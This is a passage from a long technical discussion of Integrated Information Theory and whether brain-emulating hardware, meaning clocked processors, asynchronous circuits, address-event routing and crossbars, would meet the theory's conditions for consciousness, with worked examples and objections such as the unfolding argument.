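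Mayner and colleagues' revised measure reverses this result by capping φ_s at the system's intrinsic differentiation, the degree to which the system leaves itself more than one possible next or previous state. The macro unit is almost certain to stay OFF, so its cap is −log₂(0.997), or 0.004. The pair of micro units is less predictable, so its φ_s remains 0.005. Because this is 0.001 ibits higher than the macro unit's value, the macro unit does not exist according to IIT.

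At a higher error rate, the macro unit again scores higher than the pair. At p = 0.2 it stays OFF with a probability of 0.959, which raises the cap to 0.06, well above the pair's score. Mayner and colleagues put the crossover at p = 0.096. At that error rate the macro unit stays OFF about 99% of the time, which is far less reliable than any ordinary digital component. The crossover value applies only to this example, but the example shows how a group of parts can qualify as a valid unit and still score lower than its own parts because it is too predictable.

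### Three kinds of artificial neuron

Nobody has applied these rules to a real neuron circuit, so the verdicts on the following three designs are inferences.

In the first design, each neuron has its own analog circuit. A capacitor collects charge from incoming signals, an amplifier produces a spike when the voltage passes a threshold, and the spike switches on a transistor that drains the capacitor. The voltage and the spike therefore affect each other, forming a loop. The circuit could count as one unit if the whole had a higher φ_s than any subset of its parts. The greatest risk is a smaller loop inside the circuit. Many analog neurons use strong feedback among a few transistors to make the spike sharp, and if those transistors were more tightly integrated than the whole circuit, the circuit would not count as one unit.

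The artificial synapses that carry signals between neurons are easier to accommodate, because they need not belong to either neuron's unit. A synapse can be background that carries the sending neuron's influence to the receiving one, provided that it serves no other sender. The capacitor's continuous voltage is harder to accommodate, because IIT allows only two-state units. An analyst would have to break the capacitor down into two-state parts before applying the test, and *Intrinsic units* contains no example of this.

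The second design is a digital circuit that also serves one neuron, with its own memory and logic. The memory holds the neuron's voltage as a binary number. At each step the logic adds the input, compares the total with a threshold and writes the result back. Addition passes influence mainly from the low digits to the high ones, through carrying, so writing the result back doesn't complete the loop. For the high digits to affect the low ones, the circuit also needs something like a reset after each spike or a leak that subtracts a fraction of the stored number. A digital neuron with either of these could be integrated. It would still have to score higher than its own memory cells, each of which usually contains a tight loop of two gates, and its reliability would count against it under the revised measure.

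A digital neuron could pass the test and still not match the biological one, because the macro TPM depends on how many hidden states a circuit has. Suppose an OFF neuron is either rested, and fires with probability 0.9 when it receives an input, or tired, and can't fire. If one bit of memory records this, IIT gives the two conditions equal weight, and an input makes an OFF neuron fire with probability 0.45. If two bits record it, with one code for rested and three for tired, the probability falls to 0.225. The two circuits would behave identically in normal operation. Engineers would therefore have to match at least the proportions of the neuron's hidden states, as well as its responses.

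In the third design, one core updates many neurons in turn. Each neuron has its own place in memory, but they all use the same logic. Under the rule against sharing, the core can belong to only one neuron's unit, or carry signals for only one. The other neurons would have only their memory cells, and a neuron's cells would not form a unit because they do not affect one another without the core. The core also cannot switch between units partway through an update, because a macro unit keeps the same parts throughout. Each neuron would need its own logic to count as a unit, which would turn the third design into the second.

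The core and its memory might still pass the test as one large unit. That unit would have only two states to represent all the neurons it simulates, so it could not be a copy of any of them.

All three verdicts assume that the brain's own units are neurons, but the units may be larger. *Intrinsic units* uses the example of minicolumns, which are columns of roughly a hundred neurons, with an update of about 30 milliseconds. In that case, a change in a neuron's firing time or rate would affect experience only if it switched its column from one macro state to the other. A one-way neuron circuit would also be less of a problem, since connections among the neurons in a column could supply the missing loop. Even a shared core might be acceptable if it simulated one column and nothing else. But the column would still have to be more integrated than any group of its parts, which is harder to achieve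 as the number of parts grows.

### How firm the verdict is

A critic can object that much depends on the grain and that no one can check it. Marshall and colleagues reported in 2018 that they could exhaustively search only systems of fewer than ten elements, unless symmetry simplified the search. Their model of cell division in yeast has nine elements. One only provides input, and the other eight can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Combining these groupings with different outputs and time scales gave 124,176 macro systems to test. In a typical state, only 0.22% had a Φ above zero.

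The number of ways to define a macro unit's states grows even faster. Over one update, two parts give 14 ways, but ten parts give 2¹⁰²⁴ − 2, a number with 309 digits. For its larger examples, *Intrinsic units* tests one promising definition, which is enough to show that some macro grain has more integrated information than the micro grain, but not to find the grain that has the most. According to the paper, nobody will have a complete micro TPM of a real system, and in practice the theory can at most suggest candidates.

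The verdicts are also fragile, since the revised measure overturns more than the AND gate example. In the example with two pairs, the published probabilities imply that both macro units stay OFF together 98.6% of the time, which would cap their φ_s at 0.02. The best pair of micro units keeps its φ_s of 0.044, which is the highest value unless another way of defining the macro units does better. The revision and *Intrinsic units* both came out in April 2026, and William Marshall and Tononi co-authored both.

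The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a more basic objection to macro-level causation in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He argues that the probabilities of the macro states should follow from those of the micro states, whereas IIT treats the macro states as equally likely, however many micro states each one contains. In the AND example, three of the four micro states count as OFF, so by Aaronson's standard OFF should have a weight of three quarters instead of one half. Redoing the 2023 calculation with these weights lowers the macro unit's φ_s from 0.788 to about 0.36. This is still well above the pair's φ_s, but more than half of the macro unit's original value came from the choice of weights.

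Defenders of IIT reply that exclusion fixes one grain. Proteins, synapses and neurons can all be useful levels to study, and each may be a local peak of integrated information, but only the highest peak counts for consciousness. This is a good answer to Kanai and Ma's charge that an outside observer chooses the units, because two analysts with the same TPM and the same formula would have to reach the same result. It doesn't help engineers in practice, since they have neither a complete TPM nor a settled formula. For some assurance that the neuron circuits count as units, they would need those circuits to score much higher on integrated information than their own transistors under both versions of the measure.

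## Processor sharing, central clocks and asynchronous circuits

Under IIT's rules for units, a processor core that updates many simulated neurons in turn cannot give each neuron its own unit. Findlay and colleagues tested whether a processor could still be integrated in some other way. They analysed a computer small enough for an exact calculation and found that it was not integrated.

### A computer that simulates four logic gates

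Marshall and colleagues describe a computer that simulates a target system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another directly. The computer is a stored-program machine of 117 two-state units, with the same general plan as an ordinary processor. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulated gates. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition probability matrix (TPM), which for four deterministic gates is a table listing the state that follows each of the 16 possible states. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state. Buffer units hold the result until the clock lets the data registers update.

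The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target. Apart from this delay, its data registers will indefinitely go through the same sequence of states as the target's gates.

The four gates form one complex, with many distinctions and relations and a Φ that is high for such a small system. The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero and splits into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of 6 ibits or less. The result holds across different states of the two systems. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the parts with a φ_s above zero include the memory registers and the clock.

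Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a new target, whose four units, W, X, Y and Z, follow Rule 110. Under this rule, each cell in a row turns ON or OFF depending on its own state and those of its two neighbours. (A long enough row of such cells can carry out any computation.) The new target had a very different cause-effect structure from the old one, but the computer's structures remained simple and much the same. *Only what exists can cause* states that the computer's structures would be identical whatever it simulated, while Marshall and colleagues claim only that they stay qualitatively similar. The second claim is safer, because a cause-effect structure depends on the present state of its units, and a new program puts some units in new states.

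If the result carries over to large computers, a processor machine would have roughly the same scattered structures whether it was emulating a person in pain, emulating a person in dreamless sleep or forecasting the weather.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, notes that exact calculations are feasible only for very small networks. The computer's 117 units have about 10³⁵ possible states, but its layout made the analysis possible. For example, where influence between two groups of units runs only one way, the analyst can skip every set with members in both groups.

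The computer also fails at coarser grains. The eight-update delay doesn't cause this failure, because a TPM doesn't specify durations in seconds and a macro unit may treat several updates as one. At every eighth update, the data registers follow the target's TPM exactly. But P′, R′ and S′ can affect Q′ only through the multiplexer. Since a part may carry signals for only one macro unit, the multiplexer can't connect all four. Marshall and colleagues attribute the failure to the computer's valid units, which do not correspond to the functions it performs, and to its bottlenecks, which prevent a complex with high Φ at any grain.

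They also argue that size makes no difference, because engineers could enlarge the computer to simulate any target without removing the features that break it up. They infer this from the computer's architecture and did not calculate it for a large machine. A modern processor has many cores and feedback paths that the toy computer lacks, so its largest complex may well be bigger than any of the 24, though that would not make it resemble a brain's. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to computers of standard design, and *Only what exists can cause* likewise sets aside fully neuromorphic computers.

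A functionalist can accept every number here and draw the opposite conclusion. The data registers seem to pass the intervention test that Kanai and Ma propose. If someone flipped P′ at the start of a cycle, the registers would go through the same states as the gates would after a flip of P. A functionalist would say that this match is what matters and that IIT's measure doesn't capture it. The experiment can't decide between the two views, because it shows what IIT implies without testing whether IIT is true.

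### Why the computer breaks up

The toy computer combines several features that could fragment it, so comparing it with the target doesn't show how much each one contributes.

| Feature | Basis for blaming it | Effect on integration |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow shared paths | IIT's authors name it for this computer | Limits how much one region can affect another |
| Modular construction | IIT's authors name it for computers of this design | Lets small groups form complexes of their own |
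| Few direct inputs per gate | IIT's authors suspect it in digital computers generally | Makes large complexes harder to build |
| The same circuits for every simulated unit | Inference from the rule against shared parts | Leaves simulated units without physical units of their own |
| A clock that nothing else affects | Inference from the rule on one-way influence | Gives a φ_s of zero to any set that contains the clock and another part |

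A bottleneck is a place where influences from many units have to pass through a few. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) gives an example that uses an early version of the measure. One unit fires only if all eight of its inputs fire. If it counts as a single elementary part, adding inputs seems to raise integrated information without limit. But if engineers build the unit from seven two-input AND gates, the last gate passes on only a single ON or OFF, and integrated information stays at 1 bit however many inputs the engineers add.

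Bottlenecks count just as heavily against integration in the current version of the theory. In one of the small networks that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, a single unit acts as a bottleneck, and the largest complex has only two units. The multiplexer in the toy computer has a similar position. In an ordinary computer, the path between processor and memory can carry only a tiny fraction of the values in memory at once.

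Tononi and Koch instead blame small fan-in and fan-out, meaning that each component receives direct input from few others and sends direct output to few others. They expect the resulting tiny complexes to exist at the fast time scale of the computer's clock. The pattern of connections must also matter, because the one-way ring of six units and Aaronson's grid of simple gates are both integrated despite their small fan-in.

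The effect of sharing circuits over time is harder to see in a wiring diagram. Suppose a program has to make two memory cells, a and b, exchange their values, as the units of a perfect two-unit loop do at every update. A processor that moves one value at a time needs a spare cell, t, and three steps:

1. Copy a into t.
2. Copy b into a.
3. Copy t into b.

Over the three steps, a and b affect each other. In any single step, though, only one cell affects another, so the influence is one-way and every group of two or three cells has a φ_s of zero.

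A single cell does better only if it has both a cause and an effect within itself, which means that it kept its value in the last step and will keep it in the next. Just before step 1 this is true only of a, before step 2 only of b, and before step 3 only of t. If the circuit that counts the steps is background, the 2023 rules therefore find one complex among the three cells at any time. It is a single cell with a φ_s of 1 ibit, and it is always the one that the processor is about to read. The physical loop A and B, which does the same job in one step, has 2 ibits as a pair. (The revised measure gives zero in both cases, because the copying is free of errors.)

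A core that updates a thousand neurons one at a time has the same problem on a larger scale. While it updates one neuron, the other 999 are stored values that affect only themselves.

### What a clock does to the parts it drives

A digital clock is an oscillator whose signal switches between ON and OFF at a steady rate. The signal goes to every register on the chip and determines when each one takes in a new value and when it keeps the old one. This timing prevents a register from reading a result before the logic has finished computing it.

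Because the registers don't influence the clock, any candidate set containing both the clock and a register has a φ_s of zero. The clock therefore can't belong to the same complex as the parts it drives. If nothing feeds back into the toy computer's clock, this alone explains why the whole computer scores exactly zero, whereas a bottleneck would normally leave a small positive value.

In real chips, the registers do affect the clock slightly, because heavy work heats the chip and a controller may slow the clock in response. This might raise φ_s for the whole chip just above zero. But the least damaging cut would sever that weak link, and smaller sets of units would easily have a higher φ_s.

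Leaving a part outside the complex is not in itself a problem for the parts that remain. The brain's blood supply is outside its complex too, and Tononi and Koch allow mechanisms outside a system to serve as fixed boundary conditions. The nearest published case is a toy tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Albantakis and colleagues compare three versions, each with three units, which count in the same way but have different connections. In one version, unit A affects units B and C but receives nothing from them. The three units together have a φ_s of zero and split into two small complexes. Since A cannot be in a complex with B or C, at least one of the two complexes contains only units that A affects.

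Unlike A, a clock also switches the connections between other parts on and off. Under the rule in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), the analyst holds the background in its current state, so the result depends on when in the clock's cycle the analyst looks.

Suppose that A and B in the noisy two-unit loop copy each other while the clock is ON and keep their own states while it is OFF, and that each succeeds with probability 0.9. The clock stays ON for two updates and then OFF for two. The effects of A and B depend on the clock's current state, and their causes depend on its state one update earlier. The 2023 rules then give the following results.

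| Clock | Last update | Next update | Complexes among A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just turned ON | Each kept its state | Each copies the other | None |
| Still ON | Each copied the other | Each copies the other | A and B together, 1.37 ibits |
| Just turned OFF | Each copied the other | Each keeps its state | None |
| Still OFF | Each kept its state | Each keeps its state | A alone and B alone, 0.76 ibits each |

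The pair is a complex for only one update in four. For two of the others, A and B belong to no complex, because their causes and effects run along different sets of links and IIT counts only the weaker side. A register on a real chip takes in a new value briefly in each cycle and holds it for the rest, so the last row would usually apply. That fits the finding that the toy computer's memory registers have a φ_s above zero while the computer as a whole does not.

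So a clock can stop the clocked parts from forming a complex of their own, at least at the finest grain. If a whole clock cycle counts as one update, the description omits the switching, and the loop between A and B can reappear. Most of IIT's examples with logic gates start at this coarser level. Albantakis describes the typical toy model as three to six two-state units with predefined update rules. The units change state together, and the model leaves out whatever synchronizes them.

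Under IIT, however, an analyst cannot assume this grain for a real chip. The longer update has to produce a higher φ_s than the short one, using valid macro units. The clock also changes state during the longer update, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a fixed background. It is also unclear whether the ban on shared parts applies to a clock, which determines when signals can pass between registers but does not carry them. If a clock cycle can count as one update, a clocked chip with a separate circuit for every neuron remains a candidate. Otherwise, the chip may not qualify even with perfect wiring.

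### Circuits without a clock

Asynchronous circuits avoid the question by replacing the common clock with local signals between neighbouring parts. In the commonest scheme, a sender and a receiver have two control wires, called request and acknowledge, in addition to the wires that carry data. A transfer has four steps:

1. The sender puts a value on the data wires and turns request ON.
2. The receiver stores the value and turns acknowledge ON.
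3. The sender turns request OFF.
4. The receiver turns acknowledge OFF, and the next transfer can start.

Engineers call this exchange a handshake. Reduced to its control signals, it is a loop of two units in which acknowledge copies request and request takes the opposite value to acknowledge. If each unit did so with probability 0.9, φ_s would be 1.37 ibits, as in the noisy loop, because inverting one link does not change how strongly the units constrain each other. In a handshake the sender and receiver affect each other, whereas a clock affects a register without being affected by it.

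Whether the data take part in this loop depends on the design. In a "bundled-data" circuit, the request wire has a built-in delay long enough for the data to settle, and the acknowledge signal doesn't depend on the data. The control wires then determine when the data registers change but aren't affected by the data, which for IIT is the clock problem on a smaller scale.

A "dual-rail" circuit uses two wires for each bit, one that turns ON for a 0 and one that turns ON for a 1. Both are OFF between transfers. The receiver acknowledges a value once one wire of every pair is ON. The data wires therefore help cause the acknowledgement, which in turn affects the sender, so they can be part of the feedback loop between sender and receiver.

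This may not help an emulation. In a chain of dual-rail stages, acknowledgements run backwards even if the computation runs strictly from input to output, so the chain could have a φ_s above zero although the process it simulates has none. The feedback would be real, but it would follow the chip's transfer protocol rather than the brain's anatomy. Engineers would want each handshake to finish well within one update of the unit that represents a neuron, so that it did not affect the TPM at that grain. They would also need the neuron units to have a higher φ_s than the handshake loops inside them, which are small, tightly coupled and very reliable. Under the revised measure, that reliability would count against the loops.

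Many large chips combine clocked and asynchronous circuits. Each block of the chip has its own clock, which drives the block's registers, and the blocks exchange data by handshake. Some designs pause a block's clock until incoming data have arrived safely. Other blocks can then affect when that clock ticks, so it could become part of a complex in a way that an ordinary clock could not.

Islands that run at their own speeds can drift apart in simulated time, so a spike may reach its target a step too early or too late. A barrier prevents this. Each island turns on a "done" signal once it has finished the current time step and its spikes have arrived. A tree of gates combines these signals, and when all are ON, a release signal starts the next step everywhere.

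The release signal reaches every island, as a clock signal would, but every island also affects the barrier, because one slow island delays the others. A barrier therefore doesn't force φ_s to zero, but it does create a severe bottleneck. An island's "done" signal is a single bit, however many neurons the island simulates, and carries no information about which of them fired. If one update covers a full simulated time step, the barrier has no influence on the neurons' next states, because it always opens before the step ends, whatever the neurons did.

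Removing the clock also does not change the sharing of circuits. The University of Manchester's AMULET processors, built in the 1990s, had no clock but ran programs written for ordinary ARM chips, and they were still stored-program computers. On such a machine, the three-step exchange of a and b would work as before, except that the end of each step would trigger the next. Only one cell would affect another at a time.

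A clockless version of the 117-unit computer would likewise keep its multiplexer. The computer's φ_s might still be exactly zero, because a program that never changes while it runs affects the data registers but is not affected by them, much like a clock. Under IIT, processor sharing is more clearly harmful than a central clock, because a clock's harm depends on how the theory treats updates that last a full cycle.

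### Discrete updates and continuous time

IIT's mathematics assumes a shared time step, because a TPM updates all the units together. This suits a clocked chip well, but signals in a clockless circuit change whenever their inputs allow, so the circuit has no common time step.

The analyst therefore has to choose how long an update lasts, and the choice can change the result. Without a clock, each unit in the two-unit loop copies the other at irregular moments, without errors, and otherwise keeps its state. If an update is so short that each unit has only a one-in-ten chance of copying, then when both units are ON, the pair has a φ_s of 0.13 ibits under the 2023 rules and each unit alone has 0.80, so the units count as two separate complexes. If both copied at every update, as a clock could ensure, the pair would have 2 ibits and each unit alone would have zero.

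In principle, IIT's rule for the grain selects the update length with the highest φ_s. But even over a longer update, a clockless loop behaves differently from a clocked one. Suppose each unit copies once during the update. If A copies first, both units end up with B's old state, and if B copies first, both end up with A's. The clocked pair would instead exchange states. So two machines with identical wiring can have different TPMs because only one has a clock. The example also violates an assumption behind IIT's formulas, that each unit's next state is independent of the others' given the present state. To restore it, an analyst would have to use updates short enough to separate the two copying events, or add units that represent their order.

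The brain raises the same difficulty, because neurons fire without a common clock. If IIT can be applied to a brain as a system that updates in discrete steps of about a tenth of a second, as Tononi and Koch suggest, it can presumably be applied to a clockless chip in the same way. In an emulation running at the brain's speed, the order of two transfers a microsecond apart would then matter only if it changed the state of some neuron's unit by the end of the step.

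## Physical feedback and the density of wiring

IIT requires a machine's physical parts to affect one another in loops, regardless of how the machine times its updates. A circuit in which influence runs only one way has a φ_s of zero, even if the program it runs is full of loops.

### Loops in a program and loops in a circuit

Engineers can run a loop on one-way hardware by "unrolling" it. In the two-unit loop, for example, A and B copy each other at every update. To run this loop for three updates, engineers build four pairs of units in a row. In every pair after the first, A copies the previous pair's B, and B copies the previous pair's A. If the first pair begins in the loop's starting state, three updates later the last pair is in the state the loop would have reached. A and B still affect each other in the program, but in the hardware no unit receives anything from a later pair, so no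 set of units has a φ_s above zero.

Unrolling takes a lot of hardware, because every update needs a new copy of every unit. The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At a tenth of a second per update, the figure Tononi and Koch suggest, emulating the cortex for an hour would take 36,000 copies of each neuron, or 576 trillion units, and the machine would stop at the end of that hour.

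An ordinary processor contains physical loops, as Albantakis and Tononi acknowledge in *What we are is more than what we do*, but they run between memory and logic and stay the same whichever neurons the program simulates. When two simulated neurons excite each other, the processor has no two dedicated parts that do the same. IIT doesn't count the loop between the simulated neurons because it is only virtual.

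Other theories that stress feedback are more flexible about what counts as feedback. According to recurrent processing theory, we consciously see something when later stages of visual processing feed back to earlier ones. Albantakis notes that a 2023 survey of consciousness in AI classified this theory as functionalist by treating feedback as a property of the algorithm. On that interpretation, the processor machine would have the feedback the theory requires.

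### Two circuits for one automaton

Unrolled networks are much larger than the originals, so Φ might track efficiency, the ability to do more with fewer parts. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, tested this idea by building one-way twins of the same size as the originals. Each circuit and its twin realise the same automaton, an abstract machine consisting only of states and a rule for which state follows which.

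Hanson and Walker's simplest example starts with an AND gate and an OR gate, each of which reads the last state of both. To remove the feedback, they divide the pair's four states into two equal blocks, chosen so that states in the same block always move to the same block as each other. One such division separates the states in which the gates match from those in which they differ, since an update never changes whether they match.

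The twin's first unit, D, records whether the gates differ, so it only has to copy its own last state. The second unit, R, distinguishes the two states within each block. R is an OR gate that takes input from D and itself, and it has no connection back to D.

| AND, OR now | AND, OR next | D, R now | D, R next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF, OFF | OFF, OFF | OFF, OFF | OFF, OFF |
| OFF, ON | OFF, ON | ON, ON | ON, ON |
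| ON, OFF | OFF, ON | ON, OFF | ON, ON |
| ON, ON | ON, ON | OFF, ON | OFF, ON |

A larger example has two XNOR gates, which turn ON when their inputs match, and one XOR gate. Its eight states have to be halved three times, once for each unit of the twin. The twin has a NOT gate and a COPY gate, each of which gets input only from itself, and a second COPY gate that reads the first. Under the 2014 version of IIT, which Hanson and Walker used, the original circuits have a Φ above zero in every state where Φ is defined, and the twins have a Φ of zero.

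The AND/OR example no longer works under the 2023 rules, because the original pair scores zero too. An AND gate that is OFF stays OFF whatever its partner does, and an OR gate that is ON stays ON. So in every state the pair can reach, at least one of its two links makes no difference. Feedback in the wiring therefore doesn't guarantee integration. The perfect copying loop and its coded version, which scored 2 ibits and zero respectively, are a better example of Hanson and Walker's point under those rules.

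The construction needs a sequence of blocks that split evenly in half each time, and Hanson and Walker know of no way to tell in advance whether an automaton has one. When it doesn't, they rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows how to break any automaton into simpler components connected in one direction, usually with more states in total. They conclude that every system with a Φ above zero has a twin without feedback.

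That conclusion is too strong for IIT's two-state units, because the theorem allows components with more than two states. Without outside input, the first two-state unit in a one-way chain can only settle into one state or alternate between the two. Each later unit either leaves the chain's period unchanged or doubles it, so the chain can repeat every one, two, four or eight updates, but never every three. Three units that pass a single ON state around a ring repeat every three updates, so a one-way twin could imitate them only for a limited time, by unrolling.

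When a circuit has a twin of the same size, Hanson and Walker ask what the circuit experiences that its twin does not. They argue that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two circuits with the same pattern of state transitions. Albantakis rejects this requirement because parts that interact in very different ways can produce the same pattern for the whole system, and IIT's analysis covers every subset of the parts. Flipping R never affects D, whereas flipping one unit of the copying loop always affects the other. The circuits therefore differ physically, but whether this difference affects experience remains open.

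### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, conclude that no scientific experiment could answer it. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are ultimately based on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a one-way network with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse is also true.
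3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without examining their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that particular internal workings indicate consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

Doerig and colleagues say IIT is false if its defenders accept that the one-way network could be conscious, and outside science if they deny it, because no experimental result supports the denial.

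The second premise rests on mathematical results showing that both kinds of network, given enough neurons, can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy. In one of the paper's thought experiments, surgeons replace the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a one-way implant. The implant receives the same spikes as the original tissue and sends the same spikes onward. The person still says that the rain sounds like music and passes every hearing test. According to IIT, the implant can't be part of the complex, so the experience of sound should change or disappear.

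The example is also a problem for the experiment Tononi and Koch proposed, in which a small neuromorphic circuit joins a person's main complex and the person's experience changes. If the circuit and a one-way twin exchanged identical signals with the brain, the person would say the same things about both, even if only one of them changed the experience.

IIT's defenders mostly attack the premises about evidence. Albantakis objects that the argument refuses to recognise first-person experience as a means of validating reports. Healthy adults know they are conscious, which gives researchers a reason to trust their reports. Researchers have no comparable reason to trust a system whose mechanisms have been replaced. She thinks researchers can apply a theory to machines only after it has gained credibility by explaining human experience in detail. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply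 to "the unfolding argument"*, likewise called for a science of consciousness "beyond functionalism/behaviorism".

Another objection is that the argument would rule out too much. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, and for a finite set of inputs a giant lookup table could produce it too. If behaviour is the only admissible evidence, theories that tie consciousness to a particular algorithm are as untestable as IIT. Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory because a one-way network can also broadcast information. This exemption works only if broadcasting depends on what the network does and not on how it does it, but then it is hard to say why the lookup table doesn't broadcast.

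Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that IIT undermines its own starting point, because under IIT consciousness would have no influence on what people report, including the reports that support the theory's axioms, as with Shanahan's "Twin Tononi".

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) made the unfolding argument exact for a small system. It compared a network of four noisy units connected in loops with a one-way chain. φ is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain. At the delay with which the networks respond, both give each output with the same probability for every input, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network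 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

Engineers can test whether an emulator has physical loops by examining its circuits, but they can't test whether those loops matter to consciousness by questioning the emulated person. Experiments on human brains can support IIT only where a change in causal structure comes with a change in what people report. A perfect emulation on one-way hardware would change the causal structure but leave the reports the same.

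### High Φ with the wrong experience

Physical loops can produce a great deal of integrated information without making a machine's experience resemble the emulated person's. The best-known examples come from a 2014 dispute between Scott Aaronson and Tononi. Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, much as a DVD's error-correcting codes do. Under the version of Φ he used, the system's integrated information was half of all the information it held. With a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, its integrated information would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain.

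He anticipated the objection that real gates connect to only a few others. Some error-correcting codes spread information just as widely even though each output depends on only a few inputs, so sparse wiring doesn't keep Φ low.

Tononi accepted the result in his reply and offered a simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. Aaronson's summary in *Giulio Tononi and Me* gives a grid of n gates a Φ of about √n, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000. A single line of a million gates would have only a tiny Φ. Tononi argued that the grid's causal structure corresponds to the experience of empty two-dimensional space, as when someone stares at a blank wall. Aaronson replied that seeing a wall can feel like something even if being a wall does not.

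Tononi treats it as established that the cerebellum is not conscious, and counts it in IIT's favour that the theory implies this. Aaronson's best point is that if common sense is reliable enough to rule out a conscious cerebellum, it should also be reliable enough to rule out a conscious grid.

In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) agree that the Φ of an inactive grid grows without limit as engineers add gates, but deny that this gives the grid a rich mental life. The grid never changes state, so its experience would never change. Its regular structure would give it only an experience of empty space, without objects or even a sense of time. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary and how complex they are, instead of by Φ alone. This makes the grid's supposed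 experience less impressive, but IIT still implies that the grid has one.

Tononi's grid suggests that a chip's layout could give an emulation the wrong experience. Many neuromorphic chips arrange their cores in a flat mesh, with a router at each core that exchanges messages with its four neighbours. If those routers formed the chip's main complex, its causal structure might resemble Tononi's grid more than a cortex. According to IIT, the chip's experience would then be closer to that of empty space, even while the emulated person talked about childhood. This is speculation based on the layout, since nobody has calculated whether the routers would qualify as units or form a complex.

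Doerig and colleagues describe a more deliberate mismatch. They start with a one-way network that takes part in a vision experiment and reports seeing a cat. In the middle they insert a network with feedback, whose causal structure IIT identifies with the smell of ham. One-way circuits after it undo its effect on the signals, so the complete system still reports a cat, but the only sizable complex is the one that smells ham. Engineers could create such a mismatch by accident if a support circuit were more integrated than the artificial neurons.

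### Wires in the cortex and on a chip

To avoid this outcome, the machine needs the brain's particular loops, which require an enormous number of connections. Anatomical estimates suggest that the human cortex has roughly 150 trillion synapses, or a little over 9,000 for each of its 16 billion neurons. Each neuron has somewhat fewer partners than synapses, because it may contact another neuron at several synapses.

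A digital logic gate typically has two to four inputs and drives a few other gates. Extra inputs slow a gate down, so designers combine many signals with a tree of small gates. Combining 9,000 signals with two-input gates takes 8,999 gates in at least 14 layers. A digital design would need far more than one transistor per synapse, but even one per synapse would take more than 700 of Nvidia's B200 AI processors, which have 208 billion transistors each.

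The adder tree is a greater difficulty than the small fan-in, because under IIT its gates must belong either to a unit or to the background. Gates near the end of the tree mix signals from thousands of neurons, and under the rules in *Intrinsic units* a background part may not carry signals for more than one unit. The tree would therefore have to belong to the receiving neuron. But a unit must be integrated, and an ordinary adder tree receives no signals from the rest of the neuron circuit. Designers could let each output spike affect the tree, imitating the spikes that travel back into a biological neuron's dendrites, but no published calculation shows how strong the effect would have to be.

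### Sending spikes as addresses

Most large neuromorphic systems avoid the wiring problem by sharing wires. Researchers in Carver Mead's laboratory at Caltech developed the usual method, address-event representation, around 1990. Each neuron has a number, its address. When a neuron spikes, the system does the following:

1. The neuron asks for access to a shared set of wires, called a bus.
2. If several neurons ask at once, a circuit called an arbiter lets them through one at a time.
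3. The chosen neuron's address goes onto the bus.
4. A router looks up the address in a table of connections.
5. The router delivers the spike to the neurons on the list, or passes it to another router.

The method works because electronics are much faster than neurons. A chip with a million neurons needs only 20-bit addresses. If each neuron fires ten times a second, the bus must carry 10 million addresses a second. A bus that can carry 100 million would be idle 90% of the time, and most spikes would arrive almost as promptly as over private wires.

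Whether IIT would accept these shared routes depends on the grain of analysis. At the fine grain of the electronics, the bus is a severe bottleneck because it holds only one address at a time. At any moment, at most one of the million neurons can influence others through it. This is similar to the case of the processor that swapped two memory cells in three steps.

The bottleneck almost disappears over a tenth of a second, because the bus could carry 10 million addresses in that time, enough for every neuron to fire ten times. If each update lasted that long, the neurons' transition probabilities could match those of neurons with private wires. In that case, an analyst could not detect the router from the table of transition probabilities alone.

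IIT's rule against shared parts would still rule out this description, because the router and the bus carry signals for every neuron, whereas each axon in the brain carries the spikes of only one. The closest calculated case is the toy computer of 117 units, whose multiplexer prevented its data registers from forming a complex like the simulated one. Nobody has published such a calculation for address-event representation, so the conclusion that these chips don't qualify is an inference, and it depends on the rule being correct. Without the rule, a chip with shared routers might qualify at the coarser grain, if that grain also had the highest φ_s.

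Adding more routers doesn't solve the problem, because each would still serve many neurons. Some designs connect neurons with private wires within small clusters and with addressed messages between clusters. Each cluster could then be integrated, but under the same rule the emulated cortex would probably divide into at least as many complexes as there are clusters.

### Crossbars and stacked chips

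A crossbar packs private connections into a small area. Each sending neuron drives a horizontal wire, each receiving neuron has a vertical wire, and a small device at each crossing sets the strength of one connection. A spike on a horizontal wire pushes current through all the devices along it. Each vertical wire adds up the currents that reach it, so a neuron can receive thousands of inputs at once without a tree of gates to sum them.

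This arrangement suits IIT's rules better than a router does. A horizontal wire carries the signals of only one sender. A vertical wire mixes many signals, but it serves one receiver and can connect directly to the capacitor that stores that neuron's voltage. The wire and the capacitor then affect each other, so the wire could plausibly be part of the neuron's unit. (Real crossbars often need extra circuits that complicate this picture.)

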